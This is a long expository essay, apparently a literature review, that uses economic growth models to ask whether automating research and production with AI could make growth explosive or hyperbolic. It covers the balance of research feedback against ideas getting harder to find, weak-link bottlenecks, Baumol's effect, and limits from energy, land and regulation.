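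Thorstad disputes claims about the intelligence of AI systems and sets aside weaker claims about the economy. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies the same evidence to those economic claims. It predicts that AI will speed up science dramatically, but argues that falling research productivity "would seem to severely undercut" forecasts that self-reinforcing research will raise world output growth to 30% a year.

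Both arguments work only if research effort cannot rise fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chip density kept growing steadily for four decades because research effort rose as fast as research productivity fell. Human researchers cannot keep this up forever, because the number of people is limited and no longer rises with output. If AI systems do the research, progress can itself increase the number of researchers.

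### When progress produces researchers

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let C be the computing power available to them and A the efficiency of the software, meaning the amount of research that a unit of computing power can do. Research effort is then

L = C·A

A company has 1,000 chips, each running one AI researcher. If better software lets each chip run two, the company has 2,000 researchers without buying more chips.

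We can now put this into the ideas production function:

1. Progress depends on research effort and on the technology so far: dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).
2. Replacing L by C·A gives dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).
3. If computing power stays fixed, this has the same form as dy/dt = k·y^(1+B), with B = λ − β.

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and fading if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ at 1, the balance looks like this:

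| β | Researchers after a doubling of A | Effort needed for the same growth | Growth rate after the doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 2 | × 1.15 | × 1.74 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 | unchanged | 0 |
| 3.1 | × 2 | × 8.6 | × 0.23 | −2.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, but growth fades only in the last. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but runaway growth is ruled out under these assumptions only if β is at least as large as λ. His chip example even suggests that growth could run away, because the eighteenfold fall corresponds to a β of only about 0.2.

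The test depends only on whether λ/β is above 1, which helps because past data give a better estimate of that ratio than of either number alone.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic argument for economists in 2017, before the recent boom in AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In it, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current level, with one parameter for the returns. If returns decrease, growth dies away, and if they increase, capability becomes infinite in finite time. That parameter has to cover both the rising difficulty of research and the machine's growing help with it.

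Davidson's 2021 report connected the argument to the long history of growth. In Kremer's account of that history, more ideas led to more people, who had more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Davidson's addition as a second loop, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. This loop could speed up growth, as population growth did before families became smaller, and it could do so much faster because starting another copy of an AI system takes far less time than raising and educating a child.

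The last row of the table is a problem for this account, though. It gives a β of 3.1 for technology in the whole American economy. If AI took over all research of that kind on a fixed stock of computers, and each improvement in technology raised AI's research effort proportionally, growth would still slow by about three quarters with every doubling of the technology level. Runaway growth in the wider economy therefore requires a growing stock of machines as well as better software.

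### Machines that build machines

The simplest case of explosive growth needs no research. Suppose AI and robots can do every job in an economy, including building more chips and robots. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much output, because there is no shortage of workers to run them. If the economy adds 30% to its stock of machines each year after replacing the worn-out ones, output also grows by 30% a year. This growth is explosive but still exponential, because the percentage stays the same.

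Today an extra machine adds little if nobody is available to use it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only important input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Full automation would remove that limit without requiring any further inventions, so the size of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, would not matter. This helps explain why *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, finds that automating production is a surer route to fast growth than automating research alone.

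Technology may improve at the same time. We can write output as Y = A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is now the technology of the whole economy. If people reinvest a fraction s of output, and we ignore wear, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A. Any improvement in technology therefore makes the stock grow faster. If a fixed share of the machines do research, research effort also grows faster.

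In the semi-endogenous theory, technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. A larger β makes that fraction smaller, but the growth rate of research effort no longer has a limit. Growth is therefore hyperbolic for any β, even 3.1 or 10, and a high β only delays the singularity.

This is too simple, because factories also need land, minerals and energy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu allowed for inputs that cannot grow in their 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth, which Epoch AI's page summarises. Suppose output is proportional to A·X^θ, where X stands for all accumulable inputs and θ (theta) is below 1 because other inputs are fixed. In the long run, technology rises in proportion to X^(λ/β) if research effort grows along with X. Output is then proportional to X^(θ+λ/β), and growth is hyperbolic if

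θ + λ/β > 1

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the ratio λ/β is about 0.32, so θ has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. At exactly that value, doubling the accumulable inputs raises output by 60% directly, and raises technology by 25% once the new researchers have had time to find ideas. Together these double output, which is just enough for the inputs to double again at the same pace. The modern estimates of β, from 2.5 to 3.4, put the required θ between 0.60 and 0.71.

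The Foundation for American Innovation's essay calls such results a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions. In the model without research, growth fades if the exponent on machines is slightly below 1 and becomes infinite if it is slightly above. But the criticism is weaker when the model includes research, because Erdil and Besiroglu's condition holds for a range of θ and already accounts for the falling research productivity that the essay cites against them.

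A better objection in the essay is that the 0.32 may not last. The essay predicts that the return on additional research will fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, and compares an unlimited supply of AI workers with migrant labour in Qatar, where one more worker adds very little. The comparison fits a country with a fixed number of machines better than one where the number of machines also grows. But the essay also cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity has tended to grow by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, with rare breaks when technologies such as electricity arrived. Research effort grew roughly exponentially for much of that time, so if Philippon is right, β must have been rising and λ/β falling.

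The β of 3.1 comes from fewer than two doublings of American productivity, and a runaway would need it to hold over many more, so we can't rule out that it would change. The record for chips is longer. It covers more than 21 doublings, and on average each one made the next only about 14% harder. That is mildly reassuring for someone who expects a constant β, but only for chips.

### Adding up the feedback loops

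AI will not take over all production and all research at the same moment. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how much partial automation is enough. Their model has four sectors: ordinary goods and services (Y), AI software (S), computer hardware (H) and all other technology (A). In each, AI performs a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

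f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1−α is the share that goes to workers. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in its sector, with λ set to 1.

The formula looks arbitrary, but we can derive it by following a 1% increase in AI labour around the economy:

1. In goods and services, AI does a fraction f_Y of the work, so the total labour input rises by f_Y per cent. Output rises by less than that at first. Once investment has brought the stock of machines up to match, it has risen by the full f_Y per cent.
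2. In software research, effort rises by f_S per cent. Each 1% of extra effort eventually improves the technology by 1/β per cent, so software becomes f_S/β_S per cent more efficient.
3. In the same way, hardware becomes f_H/β_H per cent more powerful for its price.
4. Other technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent. That raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. Dividing by 1−α accounts for this extra investment.
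5. The amount of AI labour depends on how much money there is for chips, how powerful a chip is for its price and how efficient the software is. It therefore rises by the sum of the percentages in the first four steps.

If the sum is above 1, an initial 1% increase in AI labour eventually produces a further increase of more than 1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. If the sum is below 1, the rounds shrink towards zero. An epidemic likewise grows when each case infects more than one other person.

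Davidson and colleagues use β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1, mostly based on the past research records of each sector. With workers' share of income at about 60%, the four sectors contribute as follows:

| Sector | Contribution if AI does every task | Share of tasks needed if AI works only here |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 100%, only just |
| AI software research | 1/1 = 1 | 100%, only just |
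| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 | not possible |
| All four equally | 7.54 | 13% |

"Only just" means that the sum is exactly 1, the boundary between fading and hyperbolic growth. For software, this is the row with β = 1 in the earlier table. Whether research on software alone could run away therefore depends on whether the true β_S is a little above or below 1, which researchers disagree about.

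Other research cannot reach the threshold alone, even if AI does all of it. This confirms the problem with β = 3.1, and the sceptics are right about this. The row is also consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu. If AI does all other research but chips and software stop improving, AI must do 46% of the work in goods and services to meet the condition. Combined with capital's 40% share of income, that gives accumulable inputs an exponent of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.68.

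Hardware counts for far more than anything else. Automating 1% of the tasks in hardware research contributes five times as much as automating 1% of the tasks in goods and services. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the ratio at about ten, but that is close to the ratio between hardware and other research, 5 to 0.54.)

Growth also speeds up well before the sum reaches the threshold. The feedback doubles the initial effect when the sum is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when the sum is 0.9. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would remove the limit to growth.

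Thirteen per cent of tasks is a surprisingly low threshold, partly because the model lets abundant AI labour on some tasks make up for scarce human labour on others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks. In an extension of the model, they find that AI can still produce hyperbolic growth if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

### How much of the result depends on chips?

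Hardware research contributes 5 of the 7.54 points in the table because β_H, the β for chip density from 1971 to 2014, is only 0.2. It would be about 0.14 using the lowest estimate of the fall in chip research productivity, and 0.3 or 0.4 using the alternative measures of chip progress.

Physical limits could raise β_H much further. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. Transistors can't keep shrinking forever, although engineers can also improve the design of chips and the way they connect them. The table keeps the other values of β as they were and changes only β_H:

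| β_H | Share needed in hardware research alone | Share needed in every sector equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 100%, only just | 28% |
| 3.1 | not possible | 35% |
| Chips stop improving | not possible | 39% |

The 13% figure is fragile, and its nearly fourfold range is large when the question is whether growth will run away soon. But the broader conclusion does not depend on better chips. Even if hardware research achieved nothing more, AI would need to do only about two fifths of the tasks in the other three sectors for growth to run away.

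If software also stopped improving, the threshold would rise to 65%. The remaining feedback would come from the ordinary loop in which output pays for more machines, plus a small contribution from research with a β of 3.1. Under these assumptions, anyone who doubts that AI will ever do two thirds of all work can reasonably doubt that growth will run away, but anyone who expects AI to do nearly all work can't rely on the difficulty of research to prevent it.

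The thresholds also assume that new hardware adds to AI labour as fast as researchers design it and companies pay for it. In practice, chip factories and power stations take time to build. Davidson and colleagues list physical constraints on building computing capacity among the factors that will determine whether growth accelerates and how fast.

### A singularity in six years

In a simple simulation from the 2026 paper, AI does all research on software and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

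Growth runs away in this case because the contributions in the threshold condition sum to 1.33, which is above the threshold of 1. Software contributes 1.00, exactly enough for exponential growth. Hardware research adds 0.25, goods and services add 0.05, and other research adds 0.03. Since software alone brings the economy to the threshold, a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to push it over.

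The time to the singularity also depends on how fast growth is at the start, so the condition alone does not explain why it takes only six years. In the one-variable equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+B), that time is 1 divided by the product of B and the initial growth rate. With B = 0.3, the singularity is 208 years away if initial growth is 1.6% a year, about the long-run rate for American productivity, and three years away if initial growth is 110% a year.

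AI is growing at roughly the second rate. According to the figures Davidson and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Efficiency has therefore roughly tripled each year, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 110%. The world's stock of AI chips has also doubled every seven months since 2022. The simulation has four sectors instead of one variable, so these calculations don't reproduce its six-year result, but they show why a model based on recent AI trends gives an answer in years while one based on productivity statistics gives an answer in centuries.

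Those trends came from rapidly growing investment and a growing number of human researchers. To extend them to an economy in which AI does the research, we have to assume that AI researchers initially make progress at least as quickly as the human teams they replace.

The result is also sensitive to β_S. If ideas in software get harder to find at a β of 1.5 instead of 1, software contributes 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the total falls to 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. A singularity then never occurs unless AI takes over more of the other sectors. Raising β_H lowers the total less. It is 1.13 at β_H = 1 and 1.08 if chips stop improving, so both cases stay above the threshold.

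Both values are still just above 1. Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to become infinite when the feedback is only slightly stronger than needed. The six-year timing therefore depends on chips, although whether the simulation reaches a singularity does not. They call their findings "a statement about possibility" and describe the simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

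### Are twice as many copies worth twice as many researchers?

All of these results treat doubling software efficiency as equivalent to doubling the research workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this describes AI research poorly. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding students may not help if a problem is too hard for any of them.

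The paper separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like increasing the number of AI systems doing research. Greater capability lets AI do work that previously needed people, no matter how many copies of the AI were available. So L = C·A overstates the benefit of running more copies of a mediocre system and leaves out the benefit of a more capable one.

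Even very capable researchers may not be able to work on everything at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and then try again with what they have learned.

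The ideas production function has no such ceiling. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase speeds it up a hundredfold. Trammell thinks that at any given time there is a limit to how much research effort people can use, and that only better technology for dividing and combining the work can raise that limit. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. Another would be a more accurate factory simulator, which would let engineers test many designs at once.

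In AI research, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a single training run includes calculations that must happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other and combine their results. This should be easier for them than for people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

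What happens next depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- **At least as fast as research effort.** The limit never matters and the usual condition for a runaway applies.
- **More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general.** Growth still runs away, but it takes longer.
- **Only fast enough for steady growth.** Automating research may raise the growth rate once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

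The test of λ against β can therefore rule out a runaway from software alone, but can't confirm one. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, there is no such runaway in Trammell's model too. If it has grown faster, a runaway is possible but not certain. Past data can't show whether it would happen, because Trammell thinks the main limit on progress until now has usually been a lack of researchers, not an inability to use them.

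AI might also speed up research in ways other than adding more researchers. Later systems may have better judgement about which experiments to run, and they won't leave to found a rival company. They could also in principle think more differently from one another than people do, which might help. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. At present, though, copies of the same model share the same biases.

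*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback in AI research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. As in the condition of Davidson and colleagues, improvements amplify themselves if the ratio of the first to the second is above 1 and weaken from one cycle to the next if it is below. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly AI can improve, because a better system helps only after it has been built. Rising difficulty can also push the ratio back below 1 and end a period of acceleration. But if companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even though no single company is.

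People could measure how strongly crowding limits AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Because the time is fixed, the experiment would separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of later ideas. It would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this.

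## How far would the tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

A hospital with unlimited AI diagnoses but no extra nurses can't treat many more patients. The threshold of 13% of tasks leaves this problem out, because it rests on the assumption that abundant AI labour makes up for scarce human labour. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how well one can replace the other.

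Suppose the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another. If buyers respond by using 1% more of it relative to the other, σ is 1, and the share of spending on each input stays the same. If σ is below 1, buyers respond less, so the share they spend on the input that fell in price shrinks. If σ is above 1, that share grows.

### Infinitely good at half the job

Imagine a product that takes two equally important tasks, done in amounts a and b. If both tasks are essential, output might be their harmonic mean:

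output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

With a and b both at 1, output is 1. If a machine raises a to 10, output rises to 1.8. If a becomes infinite, 1/a disappears and output is 2. An infinitely productive machine has only doubled output, because the other task is still at 1. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5, and other values give very different results:

| σ | How the tasks combine | Output if a = 10 and b = 1 | Output if a is infinite |
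|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The smaller amount counts | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 3.2 | infinite |
| 2 | Each partly replaces the other | 4.3 | infinite |
| infinite | Ordinary average | 5.5 | infinite |

The example holds b fixed, which is often too pessimistic. If one worker used to divide her day between the two tasks, she can now spend all of it on the task the machine can't do. Then b rises to 2 and output to 4.

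Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such essential tasks "weak links". They show that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). For three values of s, this gives:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
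| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | +19% | +50% | × 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The second row also keeps everybody else's work fixed. If the people who used to do the cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 between tasks. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1. A review of many such studies finds 0.3, and two recent ones find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ between tasks, because they include companies' ability to hand further tasks to machines.

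### Why fast sectors shrink

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s what happens when some sectors improve much faster than others. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, illustrates it with an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and people at first spend half their money on each:

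| Year | Share spent on information, σ = 0.5 | Growth of the economy | Share spent on information, σ = 1.5 | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 25% | 3.2% | 75% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 99% | 9.9% |

The economy's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by spending. When σ is below 1, information becomes so cheap that people spend hardly any of their money on it, even though they use far more of it. Further improvement in that sector then barely affects the average, and the economy grows at close to the slow sector's rate. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

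Computers seem to be going the same way. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. We would expect this fall if σ is below 1, though the earlier rise shows that a new use for computers can outweigh the effect of falling prices for a while.

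### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether information technology was already leading to a singularity, by which he means growth that speeds up without limit. He first checked whether American consumers spent a larger share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest, using data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Overall, they spent a smaller share.

Even the opposite result would not have pointed to a singularity. In the right half of the table above, growth approaches 10% but never exceeds it. Nordhaus finds that growth can rise without limit only if companies can readily replace labour and other inputs with information technology. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates this with a simulation in which the number of workers stays fixed, capital improves by 10% a year, and σ is 1.25. Capital slowly takes over production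 and growth speeds up, even though innovation never does.

If the economy were on such a path, productivity growth should be rising, capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%, and capital goods prices should be falling ever faster. Futurism counts seven indicators of this kind and Overcoming Bias six, but only two supported a singularity on either count. Productivity growth, for instance, had slowed. The two favourable trends would take more than a century to reach that point, according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*.

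Capital's share of income shows how slow the favourable trends are. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 150 years.

These tests are good evidence that computers, as companies used them up to the 2010s, were not causing runaway growth, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The build-up in Nordhaus's simulation is gradual and would show in the statistics decades in advance, whereas a machine that suddenly learned to do most jobs would not show up in earlier data. One commenter in the forum discussion accepts some of the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but still gives an early one a meaningful probability.

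### What past automation added

Companies have been handing tasks to machines for centuries, so we should be able to learn something from the past about how strongly weak links hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti start by observing that a company automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch saves almost nothing at first, and the gain comes later because the machine keeps improving faster than people do.

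This gives them a simple way to divide up growth in total factor productivity. It equals everyone's and everything's basic improvement, plus the lead of machines over people multiplied by capital's share of income. For American business between 1950 and 2023, the yearly figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and nearly all productivity growth came from this difference.

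Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, when machines did about a third of them. Machines would still have improved at the historical rate, but only on that fixed set of tasks. Because of Baumol's effect, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Better machines led to lasting growth because companies kept finding new tasks for them, until machines did 81% of all tasks.

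Those percentages come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the lead they can establish for machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

### Slow at first, then very fast

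To model the future, Jones and Tonetti also allow research to be automated, with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which speeds up the search for more ideas.

If machines across the economy keep improving as fast as they have in business generally, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income can become infinite only if AI takes over every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, which is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

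The slower projection is less reassuring for sceptics than it looks, because its feedback loops are almost strong enough for a runaway. Their strength, which plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' threshold condition, is 0.95, and a runaway needs 1. In the version where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though this would take well over a century. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula puts the boundary at an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, and they estimate the past rate at 1.7%. ChatGPT's list of tasks is nowhere near accurate enough to distinguish between these rates.

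Weak links clearly cause delay in this model. With the computer industry's pace of improvement, the feedback is twice as strong as it needs to be, yet income still takes about forty years to become infinite. Jones likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The length of the delay is uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July the fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner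 than Jones and Tonetti consider possible.

### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can be hyperbolic despite bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, since a task stops being a bottleneck once AI can do it.

We can use Jones and Tonetti's model to work out how fast is fast enough. Suppose machines do a share f of all tasks and supply them in unlimited amounts. Output then depends only on the workers, who spread themselves over the remaining share, 1 − f. The highest possible output is proportional to

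L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is here the number of workers. Halving the human share of tasks makes the ceiling 4 times as high if σ is 0.5, as in the example of the worker who could spend her whole day on one task. If σ is 0.3, the ceiling becomes 2.7 times as high.

For output to keep growing at a given rate, the ceiling has to rise at least as fast. With a fixed number of workers, whose own productivity doesn't change, the human share of tasks must therefore shrink at these rates:

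| Growth of output | Yearly fall in the human share, σ = 0.3 | Time to halve it | Yearly fall, σ = 0.5 | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% a year | 1.7% | 42 years | 1.2% | 58 years |
| 10% a year | 6.5% | 10 years | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 30% a year | 17% | 4 years | 12% | 5 years |

The first row is close to what happened in American business, where the human share fell by about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2023. Explosive growth needs automation to be about ten times as fast. For hyperbolic growth, the human share has to fall by a larger percentage every year and reach zero by the date when output would become infinite.

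Growth could surge for a time even if AI could never do some tasks. If the share of tasks that need people fell from 19% to 5% within ten years, and machines did the rest in abundance, the ceiling on output would rise nearly sevenfold at σ = 0.3, or by about 21% a year. If the same change took fifty years, the ceiling would rise by only about 4% a year. Epoch AI similarly concludes that partial automation could cause a short surge of explosive growth if it happened in less than about ten years.

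The last few per cent of tasks may be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing things like rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night for decades. An AI that could do all office work might double or triple output before these tasks limited further growth.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate because nobody has recorded enough examples for a machine to learn from. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which companies collect data as a by-product of doing business, and data from one task can help automate another. Depending on conditions, some tasks may never be automated. Otherwise, people's share of tasks eventually falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, if the share is proportional to one divided by the time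 elapsed, it halves between years 10 and 20, again by year 40 and again by year 80.

When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock of capital grow, their model still produces runaway growth, with stagnant wages. So in at least one model, growth can run away even if the last tasks are automated slowly. But a lasting shortage of data for certain tasks would hold output back, as any other weak link does.

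### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has its own weak links. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something specific, and testing it. AI is currently best at design. It can screen billions of candidate drug molecules and lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. But a new drug still needs clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, and a factory still has to make and test the chip.

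Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, which understates the problem. When the stages are multiplied, making design a hundred times as productive makes all research a hundred times as productive, however slow the testing is. It is more realistic to add up the time each stage takes, which again makes the overall speed a harmonic mean of the stages' speeds. If everything before the trials takes five years and the trials take ten, making the earlier work instant shortens the wait from 15 years to 10, so the process is only 1.5 times as fast.

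But a long trial doesn't necessarily limit the number of new drugs. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and companies can pay to test them side by side, ten times as many drugs arrive each year after the first ten-year wait. The delay does more harm when researchers need the result of one test before they can design the next, as in a feedback loop. In software, nearly all testing is digital, so AI can repeat the four stages thousands of times without any physical work. Hardware has to go through a factory, which matters because hardware research contributed most to the runaway condition without bottlenecks.

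Companies might also use AI for less ambitious research. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), new ideas are combinations of old ones. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often, but a success is a bigger advance and earns more money. The inventor profits from it until a competitor invents something better. AI then has two opposite effects:

1. It makes all combinations easier to find, distant ones most of all, so companies aim for bigger advances.
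2. It helps competitors too. Successful inventions are replaced sooner, so a risky project has less time to pay off.

Under certain conditions, the second effect outweighs the first once AI does a large enough share of research tasks, and companies turn to small, safe improvements. Bazzichi and colleagues find that knowledge could then grow either faster or more slowly, depending on whether companies make enough extra advances to offset their smaller size. If companies used to make 10 advances a year of 1% each, and now make 20 a year of 0.6%, growth rises from about 10% to 12%. If the advances shrink to 0.4%, growth falls to 8%.

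Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers in which AI was associated with a 4.6% narrowing of the topics scientists studied. They also cite evidence in the other direction. After the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, scientists did more research on proteins whose structure had been unknown. In any case, the slowdown in the model comes from how companies earn money, not from a lack of ideas. Public funding for ambitious projects could counteract it.

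### Energy, land, regulation and demand

**Land** mainly limits how large the economy can become. Suppose landowners receive 5% of all income and σ is 0.5. Under the weak-links formula, output could then grow 20-fold if everything except land became unlimited. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that ceiling in a little over 11 years. The ceiling therefore rules out infinite output but allows a decade of explosive growth. If σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 3.6 times today's output, and the economy would reach it within five years at the same growth rate. New technology can raise either ceiling by getting more out of the same land. If land is easier to replace, with σ at 1, there is no ceiling, but each increase in machines adds less to output, which lowers the growth rate.

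The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times its current output. But ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would also multiply output by about 30 within a century. Explosive growth would reach that level sooner, in 13 years, leaving much less time to find substitutes for those resources.

**Energy** first limits how fast output can grow. Energy supply can grow with the economy, but only as fast as companies can build power stations and solar panels. If supply could double only every ten years and each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy, output could not grow faster than about 7% a year. Using energy more efficiently would relax that limit. In the very long run, the sunlight and other energy within reach also limit how large output can get.

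Regulation can lower output without changing its growth rate, or it can slow growth itself. If officials take two years to approve each new product, an economy growing steadily at 30% a year still grows at 30%, although its output at any date is about 40% lower than it would have been. In a loop where each invention helps produce the next, the same delay lowers the growth rate, because every round takes longer. A law that permanently reserves certain tasks for people creates a weak link, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Companies also cause delays. Oettl recalls that electric motors took 30 to 40 years to raise productivity, because factories built around a central steam engine had to be redesigned first.

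Demand is the least convincing limit on production. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that people remain the final consumers, that even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day, and that profits would collapse if machine owners spent all their income on more machines. But runaway growth depends on investment, and companies and governments could keep buying chips, power stations and research long after households had enough cars. Nordhaus adds that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected in 1930 that people's wants would be largely satisfied within a century, and that there is still no sign of this.

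People's tastes could still lower measured growth. If people spend most of their extra income on live music, human teachers and other services they want humans to provide, Baumol's effect applies, and growth in their consumption slows towards the rate at which those services improve, even if factories produce more machines every year.

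## Could research on AI software alone set off runaway progress?

A company can copy a better program onto all its computers within hours, but it can't use a better chip until a factory makes it. Any runaway AI progress might therefore start in software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*, and it would sustain itself without anyone adding people or computers.

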